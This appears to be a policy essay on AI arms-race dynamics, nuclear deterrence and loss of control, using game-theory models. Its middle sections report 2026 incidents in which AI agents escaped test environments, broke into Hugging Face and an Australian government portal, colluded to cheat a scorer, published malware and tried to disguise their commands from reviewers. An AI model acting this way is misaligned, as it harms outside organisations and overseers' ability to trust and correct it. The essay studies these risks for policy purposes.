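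Pimpale's case depends largely on his forecast that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That looks optimistic given his own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too, since a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. But a state that built tens of thousands of identical interceptors would already be spreading the design costs across all of them, so free design would save little on each one.

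Fearon makes the stronger case about a surprise strike. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together at the first attempt, and the attacker could not rehearse against the real target. His case is weaker for a contest that lasts many years. He concedes that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect, and that how quickly the defender took countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. A government that took fifteen years to replace its submarines could fall behind a rival that launched new sensors every few months.

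China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, so an American breakthrough in tracking or missile defence would threaten China's ability to retaliate more than the same breakthrough by China would threaten America's.

### Using the advantage in time

Finding and shooting down a rival's entire arsenal would take huge numbers of satellites and interceptors, and rivals could watch them being deployed over several years. Measured leads in AI are only months long, so to gain a decisive advantage, the leading state would have to extend its lead greatly or build military hardware far faster than anyone does today.

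The leading state would also have to be willing to act. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. The American arsenal was small at first, and a long war to enforce American demands would have been unpopular. Future leaders might be bolder if they thought they could win with few losses. Pimpale notes that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using them. He also thinks the leading state could extract concessions just by threatening a strike. But military superiority does not guarantee political results, as Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* cautions in its discussion of "wonder weapons". American forces overthrew the Taliban in weeks in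 2001, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later.

Domination would require several steps, so doubts about each one compound. Suppose there is an even chance that automated research greatly widens the lead, and that each later step is equally likely if the one before it succeeds: the lead yields the necessary weapons, the weapons defeat nuclear retaliation, and the leader uses them in time. The chance of all four is about 6 percent. In the adjusted version of Katzke and Futerman's example, racing made sense for the United States only if the chance of Chinese domination was above about 56 percent. For four equally likely steps to reach that figure, each would need a probability of about 87 percent. The evidence on nuclear retaliation does not support a probability that high for that step.

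A superintelligence might find a way round all these obstacles that nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that if we assume it could have any ability that physics allows, no defence will ever look good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once. This is a fair objection to planning around unlimited powers, but it does not rule out a surprise.

### Why the belief matters even if it is false

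Governments will have to act before anyone knows who is right. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe and expect. Leaders who believed that a rival was about to gain control over them would have the same reason to attack whether or not they were right.

The belief that whoever builds advanced AI first could gain a permanent advantage already affects the policy debate. CNAS (2025) traces both the calls for an American Manhattan Project and the proposals for military pre-emption to this belief. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise attributes the risk of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Each government can then take the other's spending as evidence that the advantage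 is real.

Something similar happened with missile defence. American defences have never been able to stop a full-scale Russian attack. Even so, Fearon notes, Russian worries about what these defences might become, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot intercept.

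Pimpale expects governments that fear AI could undermine their nuclear deterrent to build more warheads and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, long before anyone has built a system that could disarm them. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a nuclear war.

Attackers and defenders also need different levels of confidence. If American planners thought a disarming strike had a 20 percent chance of working, they would be reckless to try it. But a Chinese planner who reached the same estimate would see a 20 percent chance that China's deterrent would fail when needed, and would ask for more missiles.

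## How one country's loss of control endangers the others

An AI system that has escaped its operators' control can harm other countries without the very large lead in AI that a state would need to dominate its rivals, because the internet already connects the system to their computers. In 2026, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, and at least one of these intrusions crossed a national border. The damage was small and the developers stopped the systems, so people still disagree about whether such an accident could become a catastrophe.

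### How harm could cross a border

An AI working on a task might break into a foreign server to get data or computing power. It need not have any hostile purpose, but the server's owner would see an attack.

An uncontrolled AI might also leave behind malicious code or, far more seriously, a copy of itself. If it copied its weights to foreign data centres, the copies would keep running even if its developer switched off all of its own machines. Ordinary malware shows how hard such a spread is to contain. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the American and British governments blame on the Russian military, targeted Ukraine but within hours reached companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

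Countries also rely on the same cloud services and software. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines on several continents cancelled flights. The fault was accidental, and engineers were able to fix it. An AI that tampered with widely used software might cause a similar failure and interfere with the repairs.

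In the worst case, a superintelligence could harm everyone, whatever country they live in. To do so, it would have to pursue aims that conflict with its operators', escape their containment, acquire computers and money, and defeat every attempt to remove it. It might then build biological weapons, or take over so much of what people depend on that they could not regain control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence beyond human control might itself rule over states, as a victorious country otherwise would have. Countries with little AI of their own might be the least able to resist.

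### What happened in 2026

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well several models could attack software. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet and, over several days in July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers around the world use to share AI models and data. The models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

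OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, work on its premises for six days in total. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their recorded reasoning, the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

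The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer had no check that would reject such answers, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

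The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database and several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether these intrusions crossed a border.

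In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and it broke in when the portal refused its requests. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent had run commands, taken internal files and credentials, and written files of its own. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

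Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the breach a significant escalation, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Both can be right, since the portal's aggregate statistics were not sensitive but the agent had broken into a foreign government's system during routine research.

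There were other cases. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, relaying a BBC report, says that OpenAI notified "dozens" of organisations and that the activity involved institutions in several countries. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September was ordinary use of public web pages.

The table separates what had happened by late 2026 from what people fear.

| Kind of harm | Observed | Conjectured |
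|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into foreign systems | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal | An uncontrolled AI breaks into military or nuclear systems |
| Spread to other computers | A Claude model's malicious package ran on 15 systems, in countries Anthropic did not disclose | An AI copies itself abroad and survives a shutdown at home |
| Disruption of shared infrastructure | OpenAI agents broke into a platform with users worldwide | Power, payments or communications fail for a long time |
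| Harm to all humanity | None | A superintelligence that nobody can stop |

### What the incidents imply about a superintelligence

None of the published evidence shows an AI rebelling. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents did harm just by persisting with their tasks. A far more capable system that was equally persistent could do far more damage, even if harm was not its goal.

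Both developers also stopped the activity once they found it. OpenAI shut down the test runs and locked away the main model's weights, and Anthropic halted its cyber tests the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. They had been slow to act mostly because they had not noticed the problem. These cases don't show whether developers could stop a superintelligence, which might be able to prevent them from doing so even after they noticed.

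Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents left readable records of their reasoning. Some agents tried to falsify those records. In at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 percent of those the investigators had, agents tested ways to disguise which command they had run. The fakes were easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An AI that wanted to hide its work, and was good at it, would leave investigators much less evidence.

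The test conditions made the behaviour more likely because the models ran without the full safeguards of public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But a laboratory that automated its research would also rely on unreleased models internally, so the test conditions may resemble the ones that matter most.

Some evidence suggests that control could improve as models advance. When signs appeared that their targets were real, the oldest of the three Claude models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was not on the real internet. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. By contrast, during an OpenAI training run that contributed to the main model, monitoring software found that agents cheated in complex ways and communicated without permission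 more often as training went on.

OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, a government could not remove this kind of danger by stopping one rival's leading project.

### Finding out who did it

After an intrusion, a government wants to know where it came from, who was running the system and whether anyone gave the order. The Medicare case shows that getting those answers can be slow, even between allies.

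Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- **19 June:** the agent breaks into the portal in the early morning, Australian time.
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, during a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
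- **11 September:** staff notice the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms that the weakness is real.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he announced it on 24 September. For 83 days, Australia had not known that an American company's AI had been inside its system. It found out only because the company told it, and Albanese ordered an inquiry into why Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, by contrast, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout within two days, before the Soviet government had admitted anything, because radiation leaves traces that any country can measure.

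Even the developer's account changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles had described the agents' contact with three other Australian sites as entirely normal. OpenAI then disclosed that on one of them, run by Victoria's health department, agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been open to them. An official who repeated OpenAI's first account to a hostile government would have had to correct it within weeks, and the correction would have made the first account look like a lie.

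Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. He writes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

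In some cases, it may never be clear whose AI system was responsible. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research laboratory that tests AI systems, found agents misusing American federal and state websites but could not clearly trace all of the activity to OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to make reporting compulsory and set up a regulator that can impose penalties. Such a law helps a country deal with companies that want to do business there, but Australia could not easily enforce it against a secret military project abroad.

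### Whether a rival would believe it was an accident

Australia and the United States are allies, and OpenAI apologised. If Chinese officials instead found an American AI inside a ministry's network during a standoff over Taiwan, they might suspect spying or preparation for an attack. OpenAI's private ownership would do little to reassure them, because they would know the company has held contracts with the Pentagon. American officials would be just as suspicious of an AI from a Chinese company, since a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence services.

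In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert points out that news of the Medicare breach broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. He writes that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts that no political leader had decided on. Intrusions that no leader ordered have happened before. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev complained to John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber, but he did not retaliate. That intrusion involved a single plane, which left, whereas an AI might keep attacking after its government had promised to stop it, and the rival might then conclude that the promise had been false.

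A denial alone should change few minds, because guilty governments issue denials too. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ordered the intrusion. Washington would certainly deny ordering it if nobody had, and would deny it nine times out of ten if it had given the order. The denial should raise Beijing's estimate only to about 22 percent. Now suppose Washington also hands over evidence that it could always produce after a real accident, but could fake only one time in ten after a deliberate attack. Beijing's estimate should then rise to about 71 percent.

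The best evidence would be the system's logs and access to the system itself. Washington would be reluctant to share either, because they would reveal what its most advanced AI can do and perhaps how to build it. There might also not be enough time. METR estimates that a full outside investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By comparison, the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. A direct line between the governments would deliver an explanation sooner, but it would not prove it was true.

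The 2026 incidents have made it easier to believe that a cyberattack was an accident. They have also given a better excuse to any government that orders an attack, so rivals may learn over time to discount that explanation. A government that accepts it too readily could overlook a deliberate attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it.

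No publicly known case has tested this between adversaries. In a calm period, a rival would probably accept an accident that did little harm, especially if the builder reported it first. If the AI had reached a system that controls weapons during a military crisis, the rival's planners would have strong reasons to assume the worst.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Experts disagree by more than a factor of ten about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, estimated that December that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is far more pessimistic. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the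 last.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They think people can keep control with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Other sceptics doubt that AI will improve fast enough to escape control. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, name Thorstad's paper against the intelligence explosion and a 2026 essay by Tom Reed as perhaps the strongest sceptical arguments.

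Surveys have not settled how large the risk is. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent among those asked about AI in general and 10 percent among those asked specifically about people failing to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the estimates depend heavily on wording. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

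These figures include the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, but a government worried about a rival's project wants to know the risk if the project succeeds. If someone puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence at 50 percent, their estimate of the risk from building one is about 10 percent.

Both sides can find support in the 2026 incidents. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws, and that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. More worried people can reply that OpenAI did find misalignment, in a model its own staff had trained and were supposed to be watching. The two sides disagree largely about whether such failures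 will stay small enough to learn from, and their answers often depend on how likely they think an intelligence explosion is.

### Why outsiders know less than the builder

The builder of an AI can read its logs, rerun its tests and examine how training changed its behaviour. A foreign government needs the builder's help or a spy to do any of this. Even invited investigators see only part of the evidence. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team about 1,300 transcripts but limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour during one week in July. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion had gone. METR wants future investigators to establish what safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, none of which a foreign government could learn from satellite photographs of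 a data centre.

The builder can still be wrong about whether its system is safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in early July did not understand how significant that activity was. A builder also has an incentive to be optimistic, since it could lose money or its lead by admitting that a system is unsafe.

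An observer therefore has to discount the builder's confidence without knowing by how much. Suppose a laboratory has good grounds to estimate a 95 percent chance of keeping control of its AI, while a foreign government with little evidence estimates 70 percent. With the government's loss from an uncontrolled AI again set at 100, its expected loss from that outcome is 30 by its own estimate and 5 by the laboratory's. If the laboratory improves its safeguards but nobody abroad can see the improvement, the government's estimated loss stays at 30.

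OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their agents got into outside systems, and Chinese officials can study what the companies published. Without similar disclosures from Chinese laboratories, American officials cannot tell whether those laboratories have had no such accidents, have not looked for them or have kept them secret.

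## How each side's precautions push the other to race

A government that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories may decide it is safest to stay ahead. It buys more chips, guards its research and protects its data centres. If these precautions alarm the rival into doing the same, they can start a race that neither government wanted.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes four kinds of world, based on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell the two apart. In the safest, defence has the advantage and observers can tell it from attack, so a state can protect itself without frightening others. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and observers cannot tell the difference, so a peaceful state has to arm in the same way as an aggressor. If attack has the advantage but observers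 can tell the difference, peaceful states get some warning. If defence has the advantage but observers cannot tell the difference, states still alarm each other but need fewer weapons to feel safe.

Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often does. An engineered virus could spread while scientists were still looking for a treatment. Attackers of a computer system need only one flaw that its defenders have missed. Developers can quickly fix a web browser, but a power grid may run flawed software for years because its operators cannot shut it down for an update, or because the firm that wrote the software has closed.

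Jervis treated mutual nuclear deterrence as roughly equivalent to a defensive advantage, since attacking gains little when neither side can protect itself from retaliation. By that standard, AI would favor attackers between nuclear powers only if it made a disarming strike possible, and Fearon doubts it would. The United States and China could therefore be very vulnerable to each other's cyberattacks and still be fairly safe from conquest.

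A defensive advantage would not remove suspicion either. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state, even an ambitious one, has reason to buy defensive weapons. Buying them then proves little about a state's intentions, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful.

Automated AI research makes it particularly hard to tell defence from attack. A foreign expert can learn something about a warship's purpose from its guns and range, but an AI that designs better AI has no such features, because its owners can decide later what to do with the results. Even a plainly defensive use can help an attacker. An AI that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them also finds the flaws in every foreign computer that runs the same software.

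Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and because superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody depends on it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) adds that intelligence agencies could watch for unusual power use and track the movements of leading researchers.

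Automated research has since developed in a way that weakens this claim. Anthropic uses AI agents for research and also sells its models to the public. Satellite images might show where one of its data centres is, but not whether the chips inside are doing research or serving customers. Katzke and Futerman accept that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

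Even if governments could spot a superintelligence project, this would mainly help them enforce a promise not to start one. Spotting a project would not show whether the government behind it wanted it for defence.

### How protection becomes provocation

Secrecy makes research harder to steal, but it also forces a rival to guess how far the work has gone, and a planner responsible for national survival will tend to guess high. Secrecy also hides restraint, since a laboratory that has decided not to automate its research looks the same from abroad as one that has automated all of it. Tight security also tends to concentrate people and chips in a few places, which Katzke and Futerman warn would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

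Export controls on advanced chips slow China's progress and give the United States more time. To Beijing, they look like an attempt to hold China back just when falling behind could be most dangerous. China's obvious response is to subsidise its own chip makers. If the subsidies worked, Washington would lose much of its influence over the pace of Chinese AI, and American officials could take the subsidies as proof that China had been racing all along.

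A government might bury a data centre only to help it survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival would wonder what could be worth so much protection, and would lose one way of stopping the project if it became dangerous. Missile defences raised a similar problem in the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited them by treaty in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm.

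State support for AI can serve ordinary economic goals, but its scale leads people to compare it with military projects. Stargate, the American data-centre venture that President Trump endorsed the day after he took office in 2025, promised to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion. AI Frontiers compares this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $30 billion in today's money. Private investors are paying for Stargate, but a Chinese planner may care more that the president supports it. An American planner would react similarly to a Chinese fund of that size.

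Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could push China into one, which would give American officials the evidence they expected to find.

### When restraint pays

Game theory shows how a loss of trust can start a race between states that would both rather avoid one. Jervis illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and a share of the stag is what each hunter wants most. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A hunter who suspects that someone will leave therefore has reason to leave first.

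The table applies this game, the trust dilemma, to AI. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's. Higher numbers are better, and the sizes are illustrative.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States can expect 4*p* if it also holds back, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

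Suppose each government is at first 75 percent confident that the other will hold back, so both do. China then moves a large AI programme to a closed military site to protect it from spies, and American confidence falls to 60 percent. The United States now does better by racing, even though it still prefers mutual restraint. Once it races, China's best response is to race too.

How much trust a state needs before it holds back depends on the payoffs. In their own example, Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and being left behind at 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same, so they believe imperfect verification could be enough. But if mutual restraint is only slightly better than racing alone, as in the table, each state needs much stronger evidence that the other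 will hold back.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A starving hunter may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, because he might die if he is wrong about them. If China's nuclear deterrent would survive an American lead, being left behind might be worth 1 to China instead of 0, and the trust it needed to hold back would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Americans had a similar argument about whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

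Governments may also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

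| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have gotten 4 by holding back. More trust would not help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

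*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows AI progress, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure by this measure. But the measure leaves out the harm from an AI escaping control, a danger the paper treats as more distant than defeat by a rival. The prisoner's dilemma result therefore depends on governments caring more about relative power than about a shared disaster.

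Jervis points out that cooperation becomes possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, since each can then punish the other for cheating. That may not work in a race to superintelligence, because if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, the loser would have no later round in which to punish it.

### How confidence in control changes the game

A government's confidence that it can control its own AI can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 if the state keeps control of its system and −10 if it does not. If *c* is now the state's chance of controlling its own system, racing alone is worth:

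6*c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 16*c* − 10

This is more than the payoff of 4 from mutual restraint when *c* is above 87.5 percent. The payoff of 3 in the trust dilemma corresponds to about an 81 percent chance of control, and the payoff of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma to about 94 percent. Progress in safety research, or just growing faith in it, could therefore make two governments race when they would otherwise hold back. The calculation keeps the payoff for mutual racing at 2, although better control would probably raise that too.

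In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is 90 percent confident of keeping control, which is barely enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. But they also worry that a race could cause a war. If the project has a separate 5 percent chance of starting a war as bad as losing control, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 85.5 percent. Racing alone is then worth about 3.7, and the game is a trust dilemma again.

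The two governments may also disagree about how safe their systems are. If Washington is 94 percent confident that its own system is safe and Beijing is 81 percent confident about its own, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too if it understands Washington's reasoning. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all of them.

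*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a worse potential disaster does not make governments more careful. Two rivals watch the value of AGI rise and decide when to launch. Once the value reaches a lower threshold, each will launch for fear that the other will do so first. Launching becomes worthwhile, after counting the expected harm from a catastrophe, only at a higher threshold. The range between the two thresholds is the paper's "suicide region", where the rivals race even though they should expect to end up worse off. A worse catastrophe raises the upper threshold but leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows.

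An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains this reasoning more simply. Everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so each rival treats the risk as one it faces whether or not it competes. This makes sense for a state that is sure its rival will launch anyway, because waiting would not protect it. But if its own restraint would persuade the rival to hold back, waiting could remove the danger, and the worse the possible catastrophe, the more reason it would have to wait.

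### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Competition can also make each project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that neglect safety to finish first.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

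A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is how the United States sees Chinese dominance in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows how skilled any of them is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *e* times the safety level *s*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut just makes a disaster more likely. The expected gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the expected loss, *ε*/*n*, when:

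*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and it improves when skill matters more.

If all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer wants to overtake it by taking even bigger risks. Its safety level is then its lead in skill divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

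The table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that knowing where the teams stand in the race does too. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same middling level of safety, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind abandons nearly all its precautions.

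The pattern is less simple when each team knows only its own skill. If skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If skill matters little and enmity is low, a disaster can be less likely when teams know each other's skill than when each knows only its own.

These results suggest that openness may not calm the race. Published test scores could show American and Chinese laboratories how close they are and encourage both to cut corners. But the model covers only knowledge of skill, not evidence that a rival is taking precautions or has agreed to stop. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

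The model also leaves out many of the options governments have, such as withdrawing from the race, agreeing to slow down or attacking the leader. It assumes that all the teams feel the same enmity, *e*, towards each other and that *e* cannot exceed 1, so no government in the model would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. It also assumes that only the winner can cause harm, but in 2026 OpenAI's research models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

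*To regulate or not* (2019) adds some of these complications. It models a race with many steps, where a competitor that skips precautions risks getting caught at each one. Competitors can also base their level of caution on their rivals' behavior. The paper includes cases where skipping precautions is better for society because getting the technology sooner is worth the risk.

Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their rivals had done. Their general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices once these factors were taken into account. Some players kept choosing unsafe development even when it carried a substantial risk to themselves. The analyses were exploratory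 and the players were not governments, but the results suggest that making the competition less intense might do more good than putting a more cautious leader in charge.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to do safety research together.

### How much risk governments might accept

With the payoffs used earlier, a state that could otherwise count on mutual restraint should race only if its risk of losing control is below 12.5 percent. If it believes that its rival will win unless it builds advanced AI first, holding back is worth 0 instead of 4, so it should race at any risk below 37.5 percent. That limit is three times as high, even though the AI is no safer.

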